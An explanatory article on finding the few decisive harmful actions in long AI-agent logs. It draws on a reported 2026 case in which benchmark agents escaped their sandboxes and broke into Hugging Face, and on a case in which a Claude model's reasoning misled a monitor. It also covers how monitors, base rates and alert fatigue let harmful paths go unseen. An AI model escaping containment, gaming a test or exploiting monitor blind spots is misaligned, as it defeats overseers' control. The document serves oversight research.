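# How overseers can find the one successful harmful path in an AI agent's action log

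## What is the successful path, and why is it hard to find?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on a computer system. The model receives the task in writing, chooses a step such as a shell command or a web request, reads the result, and then chooses the next step, until the task ends or somebody stops it. An *action* is one step and its result. A *run* is one agent's work on one task, from start to end.

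An *action log* is any stored record of an agent's actions. The agent's own software usually keeps one, and the operating system and each outside service the agent contacts may keep others. A *transcript* is a fuller record of a single run as the model saw it, including the instructions and the model's written reasoning as well as the actions and results.

An agent can do harm because someone told it to, or because it takes a forbidden shortcut to a legitimate goal. Either way, it can try thousands of actions in a few days, and most of them may fail. A *campaign* is all the actions that serve the same harmful end, whether one agent took them or many. The *successful path* is the smallest set of actions in the campaign that together produced the harmful result, and each action on that path is a *decisive action*. *Overseers* are the people responsible for noticing and stopping harmful actions,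 and they may work for the company that runs the agent or for the organisation under attack. They need the path to know which credentials to cancel and which weakness to close first, and they have to start looking for it in the log.

### A twelve-line log

A small invented log shows the parts of a successful path. An agent works on a server. A service elsewhere on the network holds a dataset, D, that the agent isn't permitted to take. The service releases D to anyone who presents the access token T, a string of characters that acts like a key.

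| Line | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List a directory | Works |
| 2 | Read a secrets file | Denied |
| 3 | Guess a password | Denied |
| 4 | Read a configuration file | Works, and reveals T |
| 5–9 | Five requests to the service without T | Refused |
| 10 | Request to the service with T | Returns D |
| 11 | Write D to an archive | Works |
| 12 | Upload the archive to an outside address | Works |

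Lines 4, 10, 11 and 12 are the successful path. Line 4 supplied T, line 10 exchanged T for D, line 11 packed D into a file and line 12 sent the file out. That upload needed all four lines and would have happened without the other eight.

Some lines outside the path still influenced what the agent chose to do. Line 1 probably showed it that the configuration file existed, and the five refusals may have prompted it to try T. Anyone studying the agent's behaviour would want those lines, but the definition excludes them because it covers only the chain of events on the machines, in which T led to D and D led to the archive. It also covers what happened, not what the agent might have done instead. The agent could perhaps have uploaded D unpacked, without line 11, but it uploaded the archive, so line 11 stays on the path.

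A log can also contain more than one successful path. If the agent had read the configuration file twice, either reading would have been enough, and removing just one would not have changed the outcome. The log would then contain two equally small paths, and an investigator should report both, because an overseer who blocks only one leaves the other open.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The defining case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. It had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had confined the agents to sandboxes, which are isolated environments with no direct connection to the internet.

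OpenAI found in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have had no solution. Agents began looking for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through a flaw in a server that OpenAI had provided for downloading software packages, and they turned to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host material from the test. Hugging Face thought the intrusion was an attempt to steal the solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) read the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

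Hugging Face, the victim, published its own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July 2026. It covers about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, over four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily counts in the table below come from noze's summary of the timeline, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the steps and times come from OpenAI's report.

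| Date (UTC) | Recovered actions | Steps that carried the intrusion forward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents take over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and use it as a launchpad |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July | 7,677 | A specially prepared dataset causes a Hugging Face machine to return its own credentials (04:38); an agent runs its first command on such a machine (16:07) |
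| 12 July | 3,892 | Agents create privileged workloads in connected clusters and download private benchmark files |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Agents copy private source code (00:50); Hugging Face cuts off their access |

By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets, gained full control of at least one underlying server, and obtained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They reached that kind of access across several clusters less than 13 hours after running their first command on one machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Their access to customer content was much more limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five datasets, all connected with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym, and that the only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. It found no effect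 on other customers' models, datasets or packages.

Hugging Face wrote of the campaign as a whole, "Most actions went nowhere." But the agents tried so many routes that they found one that worked. The failed attempts also made the successful path harder for defenders to find, because it was, in the company's words, "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones".

### What the count includes

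The security vendor Anzenna concludes that nobody can compute a clean success rate from the 17,600 actions. That seems right, because some of them took place outside Hugging Face's systems. Anzenna points out that the 4,914 actions of the first two days ran in OpenAI's sandbox and on the launchpad, where no control at Hugging Face could have registered them. This two-day cutoff doesn't separate outside activity from inside activity exactly, though. By OpenAI's account, an agent had already checked the 14 credentials against Hugging Face accounts on 10 July, and the agents kept using the launchpad after they had broken in. Excluding the first two days leaves 12,699 actions, which fits Hugging Face's statement that the intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

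The total also counts only what one investigation recovered. Hugging Face drew it from logs that it retrieved from the launchpad while stopping the intrusion and then matched against its own platform's records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first public statement, of 16 July, mentions "tens of thousands of automated actions" and, in the same sentence, a log of more than 17,000 events. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes more than 80,000 attack payloads (pieces of code or data for delivery to a target) that outside researchers reassembled from public web links in September. Hugging Face told them that these payloads duplicated ones it already knew about. A payload is a different unit from an action, so the two figures do not conflict, but neither measures everything the agents did.

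Even the times of decisive actions differ between records. In noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, the agent was running commands with full privileges on the launchpad from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table of events lists the first execution of code there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full privileges at 11:34. A gap of several hours would matter to an investigator deciding which of two actions could have caused the other, though it hardly changes the overall account of a four-day campaign.

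Hundreds of agents carried out the attack, although Hugging Face wrote of "the agent" in the singular. Wijk and colleagues, who had OpenAI's transcripts, found about 1,200 agents exchanging notes on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Their main evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, each the record of one run, so no single transcript covered the whole campaign.

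### How failures hide a path

The most obvious difficulty is the length of the log. At half a minute per action, a person would need about 147 hours to read the recovered log once, without stopping to decode anything. Grouping the actions has limited benefit, because the 6,280 clusters hold fewer than three actions each on average. Hugging Face judged reconstruction by hand impractical and built a pipeline of language models to do it instead.

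Reading every line would not be enough, because whether an action is decisive depends on its relation to other actions. A person could check all 495 sets of four lines in the twelve-line log, but a log of 17,613 lines contains about four quadrillion such sets, which is too many to test. Investigators have to follow connections between actions instead, such as a token that appears in one result and again in a later request.

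The length of the path makes it even harder to find. According to the companies, the agent reached the largest benchmark file, of 731 megabytes, in about six stages. It left the sandbox, reached the launchpad, entered user accounts with the exposed credentials, obtained a processing machine's secrets, ran commands on such machines, and used a forged access token to open the file. Each stage took more than one command. Even if the strict path came to a hundred actions, it would make up little more than half a per cent of the log.

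The decisive actions also tend to look like ordinary work. In the example, line 4 is a program reading its configuration and line 10 is a request with a valid token. The denied secrets file, the guessed password and the run of refusals stand out more, but none of them did any harm. The agents' decisive actions in July looked ordinary too. Uploading a dataset is a normal use of Hugging Face's platform, and the agents did it with credentials that worked. They used a public dataset on the same platform to send instructions to the captured machines and collect the results. Some of the actions that looked most dangerous did nothing. According to Adrien Carreira, one of the investigators at Hugging Face, every destructive command the agent sent to a cloud service carried a setting that made the service simulate the command without executing it (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report,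 while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). An overseer who sorted the log by how alarming each line looked would have put those commands near the top.

The decisive actions are also spread across time, systems and runs. The agents took over the launchpad on 9 July and copied the source code on 13 July. The path crossed OpenAI's package server, a stranger's application on Modal, and several systems inside Hugging Face, each with a different owner and different records. It also passed from one run to another. The agent that found the 14 credentials posted them on the message board for other agents to use, so a transcript could include the use of a credential but not its source.

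Successful actions can also be noise. According to Hugging Face, each of the agents' short-lived working environments started from scratch, and the agent rebuilt its tools and recovered its channels every time. OpenAI reports that several agents, in separate runs, reproduced the technique that first exposed the credentials of a processing machine. A search for actions that worked would therefore return the same advance many times, along with many actions that worked but led nowhere. This is the problem of the twice-read configuration file on a larger scale. A real campaign often has several overlapping successful paths, some ending in a benchmark file and others in a code repository.

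### Three questions that need different evidence

Finding the attack in the log can mean learning whether there is a campaign at all, which of its actions were decisive, or what those actions achieved. Overseers may answer these questions weeks apart, and a record that settles one may be useless for another.

Failed actions are good evidence that a campaign exists. Seven of the twelve lines in the example record a refusal, and a denied secrets file followed by a guessed password is a fair sign that someone is trying to get in. That is enough for an overseer who wants to stop an attack in progress, who doesn't need to wait for a complete path. The same seven lines are clutter when the overseer is trying to identify which actions were decisive. The failed attempts at Hugging Face were likewise noise only for the purpose of finding the path. They were also plentiful signs that something was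 wrong, and Hugging Face detected the compromise by correlating many weak signals.

Overseers need further evidence to establish what the actions achieved, because an action can succeed without doing the intended harm. OpenAI's report describes agents that worked from 9 July to place a doctored software image in the package server's cache under a trusted name, so that a test machine would load it. The substitution worked, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded the image. In the example, the result "works" on line 12 shows that the outside address accepted a file. Overseers would need evidence from another computer to learn whether the file was complete and whether anyone has opened it since.

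The three answers came in stages in July. On 16 July Hugging Face could say that an autonomous agent had broken in and roughly how, but it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. The detailed sequence and the list of five datasets followed on 27 July. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts about its agents' behaviour in June and early July, but OpenAI did not find evidence linking them to this campaign until 20 July, a week after it ended.

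Three measures describe how well a detector, whether a program or a person, picks out harmful items. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful. If the items are the twelve lines and "harmful" means decisive, a rule that flags every refusal has a recall of zero, a false-positive rate of seven in eight and a precision of zero. A rule that flags every success flags all four decisive lines and one harmless one, so it has a recall of 100 per cent, a false-positive rate of one in eight and a precision of 80 per cent.

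Those scores depend on the definition of "harmful". If it means any attempt to get at the data, all seven refusals count, and the first rule's precision rises from zero to 100 per cent. The scores depend just as much on what else the log contains. The second rule does well here because the example contains almost no ordinary work. It would do worse on a busy server, where most ordinary work succeeds.

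## What does rarity do to the value of an alert?

On a busy server, harmless actions can outnumber harmful ones by thousands to one. The *base rate* is the share of examined items that are truly harmful. It largely determines the value of an *alert*, a detector's message that something recorded may be harmful. The same detector's alerts can be right nine times in ten on one log and once in a hundred on another where harmful actions are rarer.

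A short calculation shows why. Take a log of N items with a base rate b, and a detector with recall r and false-positive rate f. The log holds bN harmful items, and the detector flags rbN of them. It also holds (1 − b)N harmless items, of which the detector flags f(1 − b)N. Precision is therefore rbN divided by all the flagged items, and N cancels:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alerts. It converts recall, which is the probability of an alert given harm, into the probability of harm given an alert, which the overseer wants to know. The conversion requires the base rate. The result is easier to use as odds, meaning the number of harmful items for each harmless one. An alert multiplies the odds of harm by r/f, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. A detector with a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent multiplies the odds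 by 95, but if harmful items are very rare, the odds after an alert can still be low.

Bayes' theorem predicts a detector's precision well when its inputs are right. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's results on three datasets tied to US economic announcements. In two of them, nearly all the items were genuine cases, and the detector's precision averaged 95.5 per cent. In the third, only 10.5 per cent were genuine, and precision fell to 18.3 per cent, close to the 17.7 per cent that the theorem predicts.

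### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to the automatic search of computer records for break-ins. The fallacy is the habit of ignoring the base rate. In the paper's medical example, one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test gives the right result for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

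Axelsson then imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, give a base rate of 20 records in a million. He treated ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day. One security officer, who has other duties, reads the alerts, and Axelsson assumed that this person would tolerate about half of them being false.

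| Recall | False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Recall makes little difference here. Losing 30 points of recall lowers precision by 8 points, while a false-positive rate 100 times higher makes the alerts almost worthless. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance. He compared his required rate of 1 in 100,000 with published test results and found that several systems had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though the best came close to the requirement.

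The theorem is sound, but some of the assumptions are weak, as Axelsson himself acknowledged. He called his probabilities subjective. How many false alerts an officer will tolerate is a question for psychology, and nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection, so he relied on research on power stations, mills and ships. He also conceded that an intruder posing as a legitimate user might leave traces in far more than the ten records he assumed.

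Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a later study of one large operations centre where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. That precision is one two-hundredth of the lowest in the table. Erbacher et al., in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, accept that false positives are numerous and ask researchers to analyse them as deeply as true positives.

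The most important assumption is that the officer judges each alert alone and has to act on it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* drops this assumption and analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 70 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. At Axelsson's base rate, an alert from one of them is right about 1.4 per cent of the time. If both flag the same event and their errors are independent, each alert multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 700, and the pair is right about 91 per cent of the time. Requiring both alerts lowers recall to 49 per cent. Axelsson's strong argument against relying on isolated alerts is therefore a good deal weaker against combining them.

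### Twenty decisive actions in 17,600

Suppose that 20 of the 17,600 actions in a log as long as the one from July are decisive, and that a detector has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Apart from the length of the log, these numbers are invented. The detector flags 19 of the 20 decisive actions and about 176 of the other 17,580, so the formula gives a precision of just under 10 per cent.

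This is a good detector for an investigator working after the event. The 195 alerts include nearly the whole path and, at half a minute per action, take a little over an hour and a half to read, against 147 hours for the whole log. An overseer who receives the same alerts one at a time, mixed with others from harmless work, may find the detector less useful. Perfect recall would barely help, raising precision only to about 10.2 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise precision to 52 per cent.

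The absence of an alert is also weak evidence. Of the roughly 17,405 actions that the detector leaves unflagged, 99.99 per cent are not decisive, compared with 99.89 per cent of all actions in the log.

A detector reading an attacker's log would probably have a false-positive rate above 1 per cent. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested programs that read an agent's tool calls for signs that planted instructions had redirected it. One of them, a simple statistical model, had an AUROC of 0.879, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. With the alert threshold fixed in training and attacks in 2 per cent of sessions, 7.6 per cent of the model's alerts were true, or about 12 false alerts for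 every true one. If attacks occurred in 0.1 per cent of sessions, 0.4 per cent of its alerts would be true.

The model also flagged some kinds of harmless session much more than others. It flagged 11.8 per cent of plain harmless sessions, 21.8 per cent of failed attacks, and 38.7 per cent of the harmless sessions that were hardest to tell from attacks. At the same 2 per cent attack rate, its precision could range from 3.9 to 11.7 per cent depending only on the mix of harmless sessions. These rates are for whole sessions and won't transfer to single actions. But the model would probably still flag failed attacks more often than plain harmless actions, and failed attacks make up most of the non-decisive lines in an attacker's log.

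Published scores rarely show how rarity affects the value of an alert. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test items, and no evaluation varied the share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a set in which 87 per cent of runs had failed, and warns that at realistic failure rates most flags would be false. It recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. Readers need at least the precision and the base rate, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict an agent's misconduct, reports both.

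### Many tries

Each further try gives an agent another chance to succeed and its overseers another chance to notice. If each try succeeds with probability p, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a detector flags each try with probability d, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. Both formulas assume that the tries are independent. The table uses p = 0.1 per cent and d = 1 per cent, again for illustration.

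| Tries | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least one alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With these values, an alert has a 91 per cent chance of coming before the first success. Even a poor detector is likely to flag a persistent attacker before an attempt succeeds, as long as each attempt is more likely to be flagged than to succeed.

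However, the alerts are seldom about the decisive action. After 1,000 tries, the detector has raised about ten alerts, which make the campaign easy to notice, but almost all of them are on failures. If one try succeeded, the chance that the detector flagged it is still 1 per cent, however many other tries there were. The chance may well be lower, since decisive actions tend to look ordinary.

Harmless agents also take many actions. Suppose a company has 10,000 harmless runs of 1,000 actions each, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per action. The chance that a run raises no false alerts is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so about 6,300 of the runs raise at least one. If the company's records also contain a single harmful run, knowing that a run raised an alert is nearly useless for finding it.

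If errors are independent, counting the alerts in each run restores most of the value that alerts lose because harm is rare. A harmless run averages one false alert. A harmful run of 1,000 tries, each with a 1 per cent chance of detection, averages ten. An overseer who reviews only runs with eight or more alerts will catch the harmful run about 78 per cent of the time and review, on average, only 0.1 harmless runs.

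### When errors are not independent

False alerts tend to come in bunches, because one harmless habit can trigger the same rule repeatedly. In the example, the 10,000 runs produce about 10,000 false alerts. Suppose they all come from 500 runs that use a tool the detector misclassifies, with 20 alerts in each. Only 500 harmless runs now contain an alert, instead of 6,300, but all 500 pass the threshold of eight and outrank the harmful run. Ranking runs by alert count worked well when the false alerts were scattered at random, but here it puts the harmful run last among the runs with alerts.

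Looking for different kinds of alert is a partial remedy. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) observe that a harmless misconfiguration may cause many alerts but usually sets off only one or two detection rules, while a multi-step attack is more likely to set off several. They therefore score an alert partly by how many different rules fired on the same machine or account at about the same time. In terms of Bayes' theorem, a second alert from the same rule may barely change the odds of an attack, while one from an unrelated rule can multiply them again.

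A change in the work can also shift the error rate for every run at once. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that their simple model had learned in training, its false-positive rate rose from 19 to 66 per cent. The rate for a more sophisticated model, which read the calls in sequence, rose from 4.5 to 74 per cent. A company that gives its agents new tools could see a similar sudden rise in false positives, and an overseer might mistake it for an attack.

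Correlated misses are more dangerous because the figures in the table above don't hold for them. If a detector has a 1 per cent chance of recognising an attacker's method, and recognises either every use of it or none, the chance of an alert is 1 per cent whether the attacker tries once or 10,000 times.

Anthropic found a miss of this kind when it reviewed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later ran newer monitors over the record. One set, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that it was a simulation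 too. More actions with the same reasoning would probably not have helped. Another type of monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

Two detectors that each miss 5 per cent of attacks will together miss 0.25 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 5 per cent if they miss the same attacks.

### Action, cluster, run or campaign

Every figure so far depends on the unit the detector judges. The table applies the hypothetical count of 20 decisive actions to the July records and gives the highest possible base rate for each unit. That rate occurs when each decisive action falls in a different cluster or run. The number of runs comes from OpenAI's transcripts and the other numbers come from Hugging Face's log, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

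| Unit | Number | Highest share containing a decisive action | A correct alert narrows the search to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 17,613 | 0.11% | One step |
| Cluster | about 6,280 | 0.32% | About three steps, on average |
| Run | about 1,300 | 1.5% | One agent's work on one task |
| Campaign | 1 | 100% | The whole log |

A larger unit has a higher base rate, which favours precision, but it also gives the detector more chances to raise a false alert. A correct alert also leaves more to read. The best unit depends on the question. To learn whether an attack is happening, an overseer can use the largest unit that combines weak signals, as Hugging Face did in July with the help of language models. To find the decisive actions, an investigator must eventually examine single steps.

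A detector can score well at one level of detail and poorly at another. *NODLINK* (2023) describes a system that searches for attacks in provenance graphs, which map how programs, files and connections affected one another. The paper reports one set of scores that counts a flagged graph as correct if it contains any attack steps, and another for the individual items in the graph. A system could therefore score perfectly on graphs by flagging only those that contain attacks, even if each one mixed a handful of attack steps with hundreds of innocent ones.

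Labelling choices can also have a large effect on a detector's score. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out that a label on a whole process covers both the attack and the harmless things the compromised program goes on doing. The scored path can also leave out failed attempts, so a detector may lose points for correctly flagging one. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of such evaluations, reports a precision of 0.938 in a case where only seven of the alarms fell on labelled items, under a scoring rule that also gave credit for alarms in the neighbourhood of a labelled item.

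### Rates measured on working agents

The most useful figures for single actions come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code is a programming agent, and auto mode is a classifier that approves or blocks its actions in place of the user. In a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier's fast first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which re-examines only the flagged actions, reduced this to 0.4 per cent. The full system missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

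Precision, the share of blocks that are correct, also depends on how common dangerous actions are. These samples don't reflect that rate because Anthropic collected the dangerous actions separately. About 17 per cent of blocks would be correct if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, and about 2 per cent if one in 10,000 were.

At a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a run of 1,000 judged actions has about a 98 per cent chance of at least one false block. Anthropic designed its system to allow for this, so a block doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach, and the system calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. This is a counting rule, like the threshold of eight. If errors were independent, three false blocks in a row would occur in only about one such run in 16,000. But an agent that keeps retrying a harmless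 action that the classifier misreads could reach three blocks in three steps.

Figures for whole sessions are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a customer's engineering team had at least one block in roughly 10 per cent of its sessions since mid-May 2026. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but if the average session had about 26 judged actions, a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent would produce the same 10 per cent from false blocks alone. Somebody would have to check the blocks to tell the two explanations apart.

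Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer to measuring precision. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, and in 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Anthropic presents these figures as a comparison of the two modes, but they also mean that well over nine in ten flagged sessions contained no such harm, though some may have contained lesser harm.

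The best measured base rate comes from Anthropic's search for the incidents in the security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or one run in 23,500. The scan missed some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and ordinary testing. It filtered these for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents, across seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

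That is one run in about 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower than in the first pool, though the models are largely the same. The base rate therefore depends on which pool is searched. Even among the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, a reviewer with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would have raised about 9,200 false alerts and seven true ones. These rates also count only the incidents that were found, and the fourth incident shows that a careful search can miss one.

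People see very little of this volume. According to rud.is (2026), a blog that went through Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a second-stage filter passes about 50 agent transcripts a week to researchers for manual review. With so few reviewed, the problem becomes choosing which ones to read.

### Choosing what to read

Random sampling, the simplest choice, fails for rare actions. If an investigator draws 100 of the 17,600 actions at random, each of the 20 decisive actions has a 0.57 per cent chance of being in the sample, and the chance of catching at least one is about 11 per cent. The investigator would need to draw about 2,450 actions for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, and about 17,555, nearly the whole log, for a 95 per cent chance of catching all 20. Finding none in a sample of 100 also proves little, because that result is compatible with a rate of nearly 3 per cent,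 or about 520 decisive actions in the log.

Random samples are still useful for checking the detector. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reviewing flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. Sampling can reveal that a detector misses a common kind of harm, but it will hardly ever reveal a rare one. In the worked example, a single decisive action is hidden among some 17,400 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 1,000 would include it about 6 per cent of the time.

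Stratified sampling means dividing the log into groups and reading a larger share of the groups where harm seems likely. Suppose that 400 of the 17,600 actions either use a credential for the first time or send data out, and that these 400 contain 15 of the 20 decisive actions. An investigator who reads 80 of them, and 20 of the remaining 17,200, has about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one decisive action, compared with 11 per cent from reading 100 actions at random. The gain depends on the choice of groups. If the 400 held no decisive actions, the chance would drop to about 2 per cent.

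The investigator needs to correct such a sample before using it to describe the whole log, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also stresses. Each action read in the small group stands for five actions, and each one in the large group stands for 860. If the investigator finds three decisive actions, all in the small group, the weighted estimate for the whole log is 15. Treating the 100 actions as a plain random sample would give an estimate of 3 per cent of the log, or 528.

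Ranking puts every item in order, so people can start at the top and stop when their time runs out. Uetz and colleagues turned a common alerting method into a ranking by scoring alerts on severity, how many others occurred nearby, the variety of rules involved, rarity, and whether they recurred at regular intervals. Across eight sets of alerts, most of them from test networks, the combined score averaged an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.72 for severity alone. That should bring an analyst to the affected machine or account much sooner. But the method can't rank an action that raised no alert, and in a campaign full of failed attempts, the dense, varied bursts of alerts at the top may come mostly from those failures.

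*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) ranks the actions themselves without a prior description of the harm. The tool summarises each action, places similar ones close together, and compares groups of runs, such as different models on the same test. A reader then starts with actions that are unusually common in one group. On three sets of records, the reader reached the first confirmed misbehaviour at about the 1st, 3rd and 4th action respectively, compared with the 6th, 29th and 91st under random sampling.

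Those agents had repeated their misbehaviour many times, which made it easier to find. In one of the three sets, 79 of 4,006 actions (2 per cent) searched a project's history in the way that exposed the answers. That base rate is about 17 times the one in the worked example, where 20 of 17,600 actions are decisive. Someone checking those 17,600 actions in random order would need to read about 840 on average to reach the first decisive one, so a good ranking could save more reading there. But an action that an agent took only once forms no dense group for such a comparison to detect, and many steps on a successful path may occur only once.

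## Why do people miss or dismiss the alert that matters?

Even when a good ranking puts an alert in front of someone, that person may do nothing about it. In 2013, attackers put malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts how Target's new malware detector raised an alarm. Analysts in the company's security operations centre in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Target's staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically.

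The usual explanation for such cases is *alert fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to alerts and respond to them less when most prove false. The term often covers three different problems. If there are too many alerts, some go unread. If too few are true, people expect to find nothing and read them less carefully. If an alert lacks context, even a careful, well-rested reader may misjudge it. Hiring more analysts would help with the first problem but do little for the other two.

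Some of these causes can be measured. Ndichu and colleagues propose tracking the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, which reflects the number of alerts, and how much analysts' accuracy falls during a shift. Few studies have measured either in a working operations centre.

### Too many alerts

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines 115.6 million alerts from a network monitor at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Only about 0.01 per cent of the centre's alerts were linked to a true attack. The monitor produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At half a minute each, even 24,000 alerts would take 200 hours to read, more than the centre's nine-member security team could manage in a day. Since 2020, a router has dealt with some of the alerts automatically.

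Hospitals have counted their alarms more thoroughly than most security teams have. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found 88.8 per cent of them false. Many of the true alarms needed no treatment. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to treat.

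Smaller counts show the same general pattern, though the exact rates differ. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* cites a count of 2,942 alarms, of which 86 per cent were false and 8 per cent mattered clinically. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* includes a count of 2,176 alarms, of which 68 per cent were false, 26 per cent were set off by staff handling the patient or equipment, and about 5 per cent led to a change in treatment.

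These studies measure the burden on staff, but the evidence about how staff respond to it comes largely from individual cases. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

According to Ndichu and colleagues, security analysts facing too many alerts suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity, and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. An attacker can exploit this by launching feints purely to use up defenders' attention, as Huang and Zhu (2021) model in *RADAMS*. Their work is theory and simulation, not a study of real operators. An AI agent that fails thousands of times could use up its overseers' attention in the same way without intending to.

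### Too few true ones

Rarity lowers a detector's precision, and it also seems to make people worse at spotting the true cases. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did.

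Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, found a similar effect in a simulated office job. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent carried an attack. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. Each person at that rate received only three attacks, so the result is better evidence about the group than about any one participant.

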